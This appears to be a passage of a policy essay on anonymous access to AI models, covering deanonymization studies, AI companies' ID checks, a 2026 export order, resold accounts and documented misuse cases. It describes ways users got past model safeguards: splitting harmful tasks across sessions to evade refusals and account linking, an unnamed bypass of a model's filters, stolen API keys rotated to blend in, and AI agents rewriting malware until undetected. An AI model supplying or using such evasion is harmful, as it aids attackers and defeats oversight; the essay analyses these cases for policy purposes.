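DuckDuckGo's terms say that if someone includes personal information in a prompt, "no one can tell" whether that person or somebody else submitted it. This is reasonable as a claim about the data DuckDuckGo removes, but people also reveal themselves by what they ask and how they write, which the AI company still sees.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, tested how well a company could recognize its own customers after they had switched to an anonymous proxy. They used two collections of real conversations:

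| | WildChat | SWE-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of conversation | General chats with OpenAI's models | Programmers working with AI coding agents |
| Users | 25,357 | 146 |
| Conversations | 172,509 | 3,989 |
| Typical length of the user's side | 45 words | 58 words |

The researchers sorted each collection by time. They treated the most recent quarter of the conversations as anonymous, as if everyone had switched to a proxy on the same day, and the earlier ones as the company's records of named customers. They had already removed personal details that could make the task too easy, including programmers' usernames, file paths and web addresses.

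They then used a Google model to turn each conversation into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that places similar texts close together. In the simplest version of the attack, the company looks for the known conversation closest to the anonymous one. If the two are close enough, it concludes the same person wrote both. Otherwise, it assumes the author is a stranger.

A company can make this test stricter or looser. When the test wrongly matched no more than 10 percent of strangers to known users, it correctly linked at least one conversation to its author for 50 to 75 percent of the known programmers and up to about 10 percent of the WildChat users. Random guessing would have done so for no more than 5 percent and 1 percent, respectively. Older records worked less well, but still much better than guessing.

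The figure for programmers comes from only about 30 people. They were probably easier to recognize because each had far more conversations and kept returning to the same projects. With WildChat, the company had to pick the right person from a much larger group, using fewer conversations. The WildChat figure is therefore the better guide to ordinary users, though it may be somewhat low. The researchers couldn't always tell when one person had used two devices, so they sometimes counted a correct match as a mistake.

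Rewriting the questions made no meaningful difference to how many people the company could identify. Pham and colleagues tried a program that changed the writing style, another that replaced names and removed habits such as unusual capitalization, and extra text designed to mislead the software that compares conversations. One reason these methods didn't help much is that a single recognizable conversation is enough to identify someone, however well the others are disguised.

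Even without named records, the company could sort anonymous conversations into groups that seemed to have the same author. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its groups scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple guesses. A service that gives users a new key for each session therefore can't guarantee that their sessions stay separate.

### Finding a name on the open web

The proxy study assumes that the company already has an account in the user's name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that such an account isn't always necessary. The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarized what each person had written and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then asked an AI agent with web search to work out who the person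 was.

The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67 percent. When it gave a name, it was right about 90 percent of the time. The researchers stress that it used the same kinds of clues a skilled investigator would, such as a person's job, city and interests. Such an investigation used to take a person hours, but each of the agent's attempts cost between $1 and $4.

People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying hard to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most anonymous users. A second test used more realistic material: interviews an AI had conducted with 125 scientists about their work, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues tried their agent on 33 of the scientists, who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right, though they had to check the matches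 by hand and couldn't be certain.

People who write more are much easier to identify. In another experiment, the researchers tried to match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with the same users' comments in more specialized ones. At the setting where nine out of ten matches were correct, they found 3 percent of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

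### Who bears the risk

Anonymous access to AI models is therefore less anonymous than it looks. A company could try to recognize returning banned customers with the same methods that weaken users' anonymity, but the evidence doesn't support relying on them for this. These methods therefore aren't a good reason to consider anonymous access safer to allow.

Suppose 1,000 people use a proxy, and the AI company has records of 100 of them from earlier accounts. At the rates Pham and colleagues measured for WildChat, the company would correctly recognize about ten of those 100 and wrongly match about 90 of the other 900 to customers it knew, so roughly nine in ten matches would be wrong. If the company had records of 900 of the 1,000 instead, about 90 matches would be correct and ten wrong. But a company usually can't tell which situation it is in, because the proxy hides who its users are.

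Such a match could still give police a lead in a serious investigation, if they then looked for other evidence. Banning someone automatically because of it would be reckless. A customer could lose her account, or come under suspicion, because a stranger's question happened to resemble hers.

Correct matches can also do harm. A woman might use ChatGPT at work under her own name and then ask through a proxy how to leave a violent husband. If the AI company connected the two, it would link her question to her name. Pham and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging that a lawsuit could force the company to produce users' most sensitive conversations. Their study simulated a company that tries to make such matches and isn't evidence that any real one does. A promise to delete prompts immediately, like the one DuckDuckGo has obtained, reduces the danger, but users can't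 check that the AI companies keep it.

Someone who asks one question about a weapon in a new session is also harder to identify than a harmless regular user, because the question leaves perhaps 45 words to compare with other text. A patient who comes back every week to ask about her illness, her job and her children gives a company much more to identify her with, although nobody has any reason to look for her.

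## The record of identity checks at AI companies

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks every user for ID. They check users whose accounts look suspicious, who may be under 18, or who want certain advanced or risky capabilities. Anonymous access has to be compared with these partial checks, not with a system that identifies every user.

### OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced ID checks for developers who connect their own software to its models. Someone at the developer's organization had to show a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* reports that the checks were meant to prevent misuse and the theft of intellectual property. They followed investigations into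 data extraction by a group linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

Developers in a forum thread, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, worked out which models and features required OpenAI's identity check. Without it, those in the lower usage tiers couldn't use the new o3 and o4-mini models, while those in the higher tiers lost only some features, such as summaries of the models' reasoning.

An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI was verifying organizations, not individual users. A verified developer could build an app with 10,000 users, and OpenAI wouldn't know who any of them were.

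OpenAI has since changed its rules. According to its *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI may also ask for business records. Staff can't override or explain a failed check, but a customer who fails keeps the access they already had.

OpenAI mostly guesses its users' ages. In January 2026, its *Our approach to age prediction* announced software that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from such things as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can keep using ChatGPT with extra restrictions, or prove their age by submitting a selfie, an ID or both to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes these images within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them.

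OpenAI's strictest checks are for cybersecurity work, where filters can't easily tell experts from criminals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a program, begun in February 2026, that gives fewer refusals to people who prove their identity and qualify. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the checks cover a government ID and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device.

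OpenAI also required individual members to log in with a physical security key. It first set a deadline of September 1 and later gave existing members until October 1. The ID check connects a person to an account. Because the secret stored on the key can't be copied, the key should make that account harder to steal or sell, although a dishonest member could still submit requests for other people.

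The program is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved members, and its Astra models keep their ordinary safeguards for Blue members, so verification loosens the filters without replacing them. OpenAI also removed some Blue members because of a fault in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but gave no details of the fault or the number of people affected.

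### Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, also through Persona. According to Business Today (2026), a spokesperson said the checks applied to "a small number of cases" that showed signs of fraud or abuse. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, describes a broader practice in which users may face a check when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons.

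The same difference appeared in June, when Anthropic published a privacy policy that took effect on July 8. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the company may ask people to confirm their age or identity. The policy covers personal accounts but not business plans or the developer platform. According to SC Media, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the change affected a small group whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic doubles down on safety with Claude ID checks* objected that the written policy goes well beyond appeals.

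Both accounts could be accurate, since the policy covers what the company may do and the spokesperson described what it does now. But if the practice changes, users have only the policy to rely on. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic hasn't said what percentage of users will face a check.

Anthropic handles age separately. It disables accounts that seem to belong to minors, and users can get their accounts back by proving their age to another company, Yoti. One of Yoti's methods estimates age from a selfie, so an adult doesn't need to show a document.

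| Check | Who faces it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, age | Adults whom the software takes for teenagers | The account stays open with teen restrictions |
| Anthropic, age | People who seem to be under 18 | The account stays disabled |
| Anthropic, identity | Flagged users and users of certain capabilities | Anthropic hasn't set this out in full |
| OpenAI, organizations | Developers who want certain models or features | The developer keeps existing access |
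| OpenAI, Daybreak | Security workers who want fewer refusals | The ordinary safeguards apply |

The last two checks are the most compatible with anonymous access, because someone who refuses them can still use ordinary models. A check on flagged accounts is harder on innocent users, who may have to give up either their anonymity or their accounts.

### The June 2026 order

The US government briefly made a much broader check necessary. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

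On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about both models. The government didn't publish it (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*), but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a requirement to get a license before giving any foreign person access. Anthropic had no such license, so the immediate effect was the same under either description.

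The government's order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. Some reports, including the Miami Herald's, say instead that the government forced the models offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its existing ID checks were little help, because most users had never faced one and because it accepts driver's licenses, which usually don't show whether the holder is a citizen.

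The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed selected US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X. A story that Fable 5 came back on June 18 with nationality checks conflicts with these accounts.

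Lutnick set conditions in a letter that Reuters saw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on safety procedures, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. None of the reported conditions required Anthropic to check users' identities.

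Anthropic instead trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. The dispute began with an order about who could use the model, but it ended with tighter limits on every user. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check, so this doesn't prove that one is impossible. Other companies may have to try. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. It is uncertain whether the law allows such orders. The Commerce Department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet wasn't an export, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

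### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's best-documented failure to keep people out came before it checked photo IDs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's answers, which they collected in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

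Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Qian reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that opening an account required a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. The fraudulent accounts are therefore evidence that phone and card checks don't stop a well-funded organization. They don't show whether passport checks would, because those began two months later. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

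Anthropic caught the three labs without knowing any customer's legal identity in advance. DeepSeek's accounts sent similar requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, and saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

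Most of this investigation depended on comparing accounts, which Anthropic could also have done with pseudonymous access. With unlinkable access, it could still have noticed a large number of similar questions, but it would have had far less evidence that they came from one customer.

If a borrowed identity for Claude cost $30, an AI company could easily afford to run the campaigns despite ID checks. Identities for all 24,000 accounts would cost $720,000, or about 4.5 cents per exchange, since each account averaged about 670 exchanges. The $30 price is based on a black market in iris scans that Qian mentions, where scans collected from people in Cambodia and Kenya for another company's identity system sold for less than $30 each.

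The true price may be much higher, since Anthropic's check requires a physical document and a live face that matches it. Finding thousands of willing people would also take time, and each new recruit might draw attention. ID checks probably would have slowed the campaigns, but this rough calculation gives little reason to think they would have ended them.

### Resold accounts and borrowed identities

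The AI labs are a small part of a larger market. Qian describes services known in China as "transfer stations", which hold many accounts and pass their customers' requests through them. Some charge as little as 10 percent of Anthropic's price. The customers include professors, students and ordinary programmers who simply want to use Claude.

When a company asks for ID, gray-market suppliers may use forged documents or find real people to complete the check for them. Qian reports that agents recruit such people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America. Qian bases this partly on informal conversations, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that nobody has independently verified some of Qian's claims.

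There is much less doubt that the market exists. WIRED's reporters also found accounts for sale, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Aciman told them that Anthropic uses several detection systems, including identity verification, and works to disrupt the networks that resell access. The checks are selective, so many people never face one. Qian wrote that she could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering an identity check.

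An identity check is mainly meant to show who is using an account, and it fails when the user borrows someone else's identity. If a reseller's customer uses Claude to plan a crime, Anthropic has the name of somebody who sold a face scan and never saw the conversation. That person is in a similar position to a Tor exit operator, who gets blamed for a stranger's traffic. But the operator volunteered and can point to a public list showing that the address belongs to a relay, while the person who sold the scan has no such proof. Qian also warns that criminals could reuse the scan to open fraudulent bank accounts.

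The customers also take risks. A reseller can read everything that passes through its servers. Chinese developers told Qian that some resellers make their real profit by selling these records, though she couldn't verify it. Someone who uses a reseller to avoid showing ID may therefore have less privacy than she would with a pseudonymous account. Resellers can also substitute a cheaper model. German researchers audited 17 such services and found that a model one of them sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, while the real model scored about 84 percent.

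Attackers use resold access too. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets software send requests to a model.

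Seven months after Anthropic started checking IDs, attackers could still get around the leading companies' controls by buying access from resellers. The agency didn't say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models, which need no account. It also didn't name the companies whose access the resellers were selling, so we can't use the report to judge any one company's checks.

### What the checks cost honest users

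A company that collects identity documents creates a target for thieves. Persona holds the IDs and selfies of Claude users, and Anthropic's staff can look at them when needed, such as to review an appeal. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the data can include a template of the user's facial geometry, which users can't replace after a theft as they could a password.

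Anthropic says it encrypts the data in transit and in storage, and that contracts limit what its partners can do with it. It promises not to use the data for marketing or to train its models. But when reporters asked how long Persona keeps the documents, a spokesperson didn't say, according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI's seven-day limit for age checks shows that long storage isn't always necessary, although deleting everything quickly makes disputed decisions harder to investigate.

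Some people can't pass an identity check even if they are willing to take one. Both companies reject expired documents, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs. A refugee whose passport expired while she waited for asylum would have trouble, although OpenAI also accepts residence permits and work authorization cards from supported countries. Daybreak isn't available everywhere, so security experts in some countries can't join even with valid documents.

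People with valid documents can fail identity checks too. In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a longtime customer says the verification company accepted their driver's license as genuine, but OpenAI still refused access, gave no reason and didn't allow another attempt. In the 2025 thread, developers whose first photo was blurry were left with an expired link. One person building a startup decided to arrange alternatives to OpenAI. Forum complaints can't show how often this happens, because people whose checks go smoothly have little reason to write about them.

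Age checks cause a milder version of the same problem. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who had to hand over more personal information because software misjudged their age.

The danger is greater for people who fear their own government. Anthropic says it will share verification data when a valid legal process requires it. Suppose a journalist asks Claude to help analyze leaked documents about a minister. If she has a pseudonymous account, investigators who obtain her conversations still have to find out who she is. If she has shown her passport, the company can tell them. An American company may refuse a demand from an abusive foreign government, but she can't count on that. Anyone who stole the records could also identify her.

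An ID check can also put a name on earlier conversations. Anthropic keeps data for five years if users of its personal plans let it train on their chats. If a user has to show a passport in her third year, anything still linked to her account becomes linked to her legal name. That may include questions she asked before agreeing to the check, when she believed she was using a pseudonym.

This could make people cautious long before any company asks them for ID. Anthropic hasn't explained exactly what causes it to flag an account. Tor users, whom many websites already treat with suspicion, could reasonably expect to be among the first flagged.

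Nobody has measured how many questions people hold back for this reason. Nurmi and colleagues found a fear of seeking help among people searching for abuse material, which is a reason to take the problem seriously, but an AI company can't use that finding to estimate how many ordinary users would hold back questions.

### Do the checks reduce misuse?

No published study measures how much misuse AI companies prevent by checking identity. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's requirements are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but meaningfully reduce the risk of harm when combined with its other safeguards. This is plausible, but OpenAI gives no figures. Anthropic says verification helps prevent abuse, but it gives no figures either.

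The numbers a company could most easily publish might be misleading. Suppose Anthropic flagged 1,000 accounts and asked for ID, and 400 users passed the check while 600 never responded. (These figures are invented.) Counting all 600 as abusers the check had stopped would be wrong if 200 of them were honest people who had no passport or didn't want to show it, and another 300 were abusers who opened new accounts the same week. The check would then have stopped 100 abusers and driven away 200 honest customers. Some of the 400 who passed might also have used borrowed identities.

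A company could get a better answer by randomly dividing flagged accounts into two groups, asking one for ID and putting the other under lower usage limits and closer monitoring. After six months, it could compare how much abuse came from each group, including from new accounts it could connect to the old ones, and how many harmless users each method had driven away.

This would test ID checks against a realistic alternative that lets users stay pseudonymous. It would still miss abusers who had moved to a reseller or another company's model. It would also be of little use for studying the most serious misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, because even a very large company would probably have too few cases to compare.

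## Where the comparison with Tor fails: scale, single answers and separated sessions

Website owners sometimes worry that an attacker could use Tor to flood them with traffic. The Tor Project replies that Tor gives the attacker no extra power, because "you need to send in a byte for every byte" that reaches the website.

Tor can hide a person who carries out an attack, but that person still has to know how to do it. An AI model can supply some of the knowledge and labor. A one-sentence request can set off hours of skilled work that the person could never have done alone, so one anonymous customer may be able to do much more harm with a model than with Tor.

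### The price of expert work

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how cheap some of this work has become. It contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. One problem, two sentences long, concerns a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole. To solve it, a physicist would have to find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, rework the equations for four, and write a program to solve them. A co-author of that five-dimensional paper needed about a day.

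OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right without any hints. The whole set cost $116, or $2.33 per problem.

Harder work still costs far more. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US government was considering as a quantum-resistant standard. After experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The weakness halved HAWK's effective key size and, for the smallest version, reduced the expected work of breaking a key by a factor of about 67 million. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one at risk.

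The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice. In a second project, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, another researcher sent only three substantive messages over three days while the model wrote several hundred million tokens, the word fragments that models read and produce.

A spending cap would stop the HAWK attack but not the physics calculations. If a company let each customer spend $200 a month, a customer could buy about 85 of the calculations each month, while the HAWK attack would take more than 40 years. The company could enforce the cap without knowing customers' names by limiting how many prepaid credits each account may buy.

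However, a group with 500 accounts could pay for the HAWK attack in a month. A dollar cap also gets weaker as models get cheaper. If the same attack cost $1,000 a few years from now, one customer could pay for it in five months.

Having to check the answer also limits what a person can do with a model. The model took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it worked. A criminal can test a malicious program in the same way. A novice who gets instructions for growing a virus would need a laboratory to find out whether they are correct.

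### Many answers or one

Caps and rate limits work best against people who need many answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the studio, posing as more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. At that rate of about 170,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 1,700 accounts if each were limited to 100 messages a day.

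Spammers also need volume, as do companies that copy a model through distillation. In February, Anthropic reported distillation campaigns that used 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Tor's experience is a fairly good guide to this kind of misuse. Websites and onion services can slow down a program that makes many connections, even if they don't know who runs it. An AI company can do the same by limiting requests and charging for them. But the dating studio got around such limits by rotating through resold access.

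A rate limit doesn't stop someone who needs only one good answer. Anthropic found that a customer of one reseller had used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, and the model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. The proposed research was on genes that help these viruses evade the immune system, and its results could be used to weaken a virus or strengthen one. Anthropic's filters let the work through because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

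The case shows how much expert work a user can now get done in one sitting. Anthropic does not accuse the scientist of intending harm, and writing a grant application is far short of making a weapon.

Tor's record is much less helpful when a single answer can be dangerous, because blocklists, complaints and most police investigations depended on repeated behavior. The Tor Project's advice that a site should protect itself still applies. For an AI company, that means recognizing the dangerous request and refusing it. Knowing the customer's name doesn't make the answer less dangerous, although asking for it may deter some people.

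| What the abuser needs | Example | Does a rate limit help? | Closest case in Tor's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many answers | Spam, distillation, mass fraud | Yes, if accounts are hard to get | Password guessing and floods of traffic |
| One good answer | A missing step in making a weapon | No | A crime planned by reading websites, which causes no complaint |
| Many small answers that fit together | Surveillance software | It mainly causes delay | Wikipedia editors who changed exits to escape a limit |

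### Adding up weak evidence

In the last row of the table, each request may look like ordinary work. A company might notice the project only if it can connect the requests to each other.

Suppose the odds that a new customer is misusing the model are 1 to 100,000. The customer asks for a program that reads the files where a web browser stores passwords. Most people who ask for this have a good reason, but suppose 11 in 1,000 requests from misusers are of this kind, compared with 10 in 1,000 from everyone else. The request then raises the odds of misuse by a factor of 11/10, or 1.1.

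Now let every later request be equally suspicious. After *n* requests from the same customer, the odds are

1.1ⁿ / 100,000

| Linked requests | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 91,000 | 0.001% |
| 20 | 1 to 15,000 | 0.007% |
| 50 | 1 to 850 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.14, or about 1 to 7 | 12% |
| 150 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 200 | 1,900 to 1 | 99.95% |

If access is unlinkable, the company sees 200 requests that could have come from 200 people. The odds of misuse for each one stay at 1 to 91,000 because the company can't combine evidence across requests. The company could refuse all such requests, but then it would turn away tens of thousands of honest people for every misuser.

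The example makes linking look more powerful than it is, because it assumes that every request provides new evidence. Someone who asks ten versions of the same question may reveal no more than someone who asks it once. In that case, 200 requests would count as only 20, and the odds would be 1 to 15,000.

It also assumes that the misuser never asks for anything else. If every second request were harmless and lowered the odds by 5 percent, the odds after 200 requests would be only about 1 to 1,200. It also assumes that one person sent every request, but a reseller's account may contain requests from a dozen strangers.

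The biggest problem is that some honest people regularly ask suspicious questions. A company with 10 million customers would have about 100 misusers at the starting odds. If one honest customer in 10,000 were a security tester whose questions looked just like a misuser's, the company would also have about 1,000 such testers. After 200 requests, the formula would give everyone in both groups odds of 1,900 to 1 of being a misuser, even though ten out of eleven were innocent. A high score is therefore a good reason to look more closely at an account, but not to close it automatically.

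*Magnet* (2026) and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) both examine how people can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, which makes the task hard for a company to recognize unless it can link the parts.

### How companies noticed real campaigns

Some misusers already split up their work. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members spread the work over many sessions so that no single session would reveal what they were building. They test-fired a guided rocket, which seems to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude why.

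In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy European goods through other countries, probably for Russian government and defense customers. Anthropic writes that requests for price quotes and lists of suppliers "seem individually mundane." With the dating apps, too, the deception wasn't visible in any single conversation.

Splitting up a task can also get it past a model's refusals. An Iranian using free accounts asked Claude for help with fake login pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions.

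Companies have noticed such campaigns in several ways. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. A group that investigates Russian influence in Africa tipped Anthropic off about a Russian speaker producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Investigators also tied about 70 fake news websites to one Claude account because the sites used the same hosting.

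OpenAI has found similar clues. Its *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that somebody registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that was also reportedly used for phishing. According to its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the people running an influence campaign had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports, which revealed some of their security precautions. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with a few AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger campaign, built around a supposed institute in Israel with a website full of copied academic work.

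Unlinkable access would have removed many of these clues. OpenAI would have had no email address to compare and nothing to connect the work reports to the rest of the campaign. A tip about a radio station is also much less useful if the company can't find the station's other requests or close its account.

As in the distillation cases, none of these clues was a verified legal name, and pseudonymous accounts would have provided them too.

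One investigation did start from a single request. In May 2026 a filter blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a service that was secretly giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where it isn't available. With unlinkable access, the filter could still have blocked the request, but Anthropic would have had little chance of finding the service. The operator was back within days of the resulting bans, and weeks later was using new accounts under new identities.

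These reports are good evidence that linking can work, but they don't show how often it does. They cover only campaigns that the companies caught and decided to publish, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones. The people who split their work most skillfully may be missing because nobody noticed them.

### Who is able to defend

When someone attacks an online shop through Tor, the owner can at least block the exit relays, which are publicly listed. The 25,000 people on the dating apps had no such option. They saw a profile and some friendly messages, and couldn't tell that Claude had written the messages, let alone whether Anthropic had checked the customer's identity. Likewise, a person who receives a phishing email may be able to trace the server that sent it, but not the model that wrote it. Even if she guessed that a machine had written it, she couldn't block messages from anonymous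 AI customers and accept those from verified ones, because AI output has no equivalent of Tor's exit list.

She can still defend herself against the attack, whatever helped to produce it. Anthropic writes that none of the hacking campaigns in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used familiar methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords and breaking into devices with outdated software, so the familiar defenses still help.

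But defenders have less time. In one case, hackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. Getting around a new detection rule used to take attackers days of skilled work, and a program can now do much of that work.

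The AI company is often the only party that sees the request before anyone gets hurt. It also can't easily claim the legal protection that a relay operator has as a mere carrier.

An AI company's incentives also differ from the shop's. If the shop ignores password guessing, its own customers lose money and it gets the complaints, whereas if an AI company overlooks a dating scam, the scammer pays it for every message and strangers bear the loss. Tor's advice that site owners should protect their own sites works partly because they suffer when they don't follow it. An AI company may need pressure from regulators, courts or the public to protect people who aren't its customers.

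### Could abusers use something else?

Tor's defenders have long argued that criminals don't need it. The early *Abuse FAQ for Tor Server Operators* points out that criminals can steal a phone, use it and throw it in a ditch, or break into other people's computers and attack from there. They have the motivation to learn these methods and often the money to pay for them, while ordinary people don't have the time. Taking Tor away would hurt ordinary people and leave criminals with options that the FAQ calls "better" than Tor. The Tor Project's later version says only that criminals have other options.

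The argument depends on the alternative being about as good. For AI, the obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which needs no account. Chandra and colleagues tested two of them on the same physics problems as the leading commercial models, with web access for all:

| Model | Open weights? | Correct answers out of 50 | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 49 | $2.33 |
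| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 34 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 27 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | Yes | 21 | $6.23 at list price |

The gap matters more in a long project. If someone needed five such calculations in a row and each had to be right, Astra would succeed about 90 percent of the time and DeepSeek about 5 percent. (This treats each model's mistakes as random and assumes that nobody catches them along the way.)

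The table probably exaggerates the commercial models' advantage in practice. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once and expect that human feedback would substantially improve even the weakest model's results. GLM's score rose to 26 without web access, partly because an early mistake in the test with web access had spread through a set of linked problems. The tests were also physics calculations, which don't measure how well a model would help with a crime.

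Misusers' behavior is better evidence of whether they consider the alternatives good enough. A Russian-speaking gang tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about 30 AI companies in four days. People wouldn't go to this trouble if a free download were just as useful to them. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher was planning risky experiments on bird flu. Filters on the newer Claude models left the researcher with two much weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates provided limited and mostly clerical help.

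For other purposes, a weaker or less strict model is good enough. A consultant used Claude to write software for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude but not the surveillance. The service behind the chikungunya request began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports people combining models, and OpenAI's February 2026 report gives a Chinese influence operator as an example.

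Tor's argument is therefore fairly strong for spam, fake profiles and routine programming, and weak for the hardest tasks. It gets stronger as open-weight models catch up with today's leading models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and nobody can take it back. Restricting anonymous access to the strongest models mainly allows time to prepare for that.

The closest equivalent of the stolen phone is stolen access to a commercial model, which lets an abuser use a leading model under somebody else's name. One French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that let software use a customer's account. The hacker's program switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the real owners.

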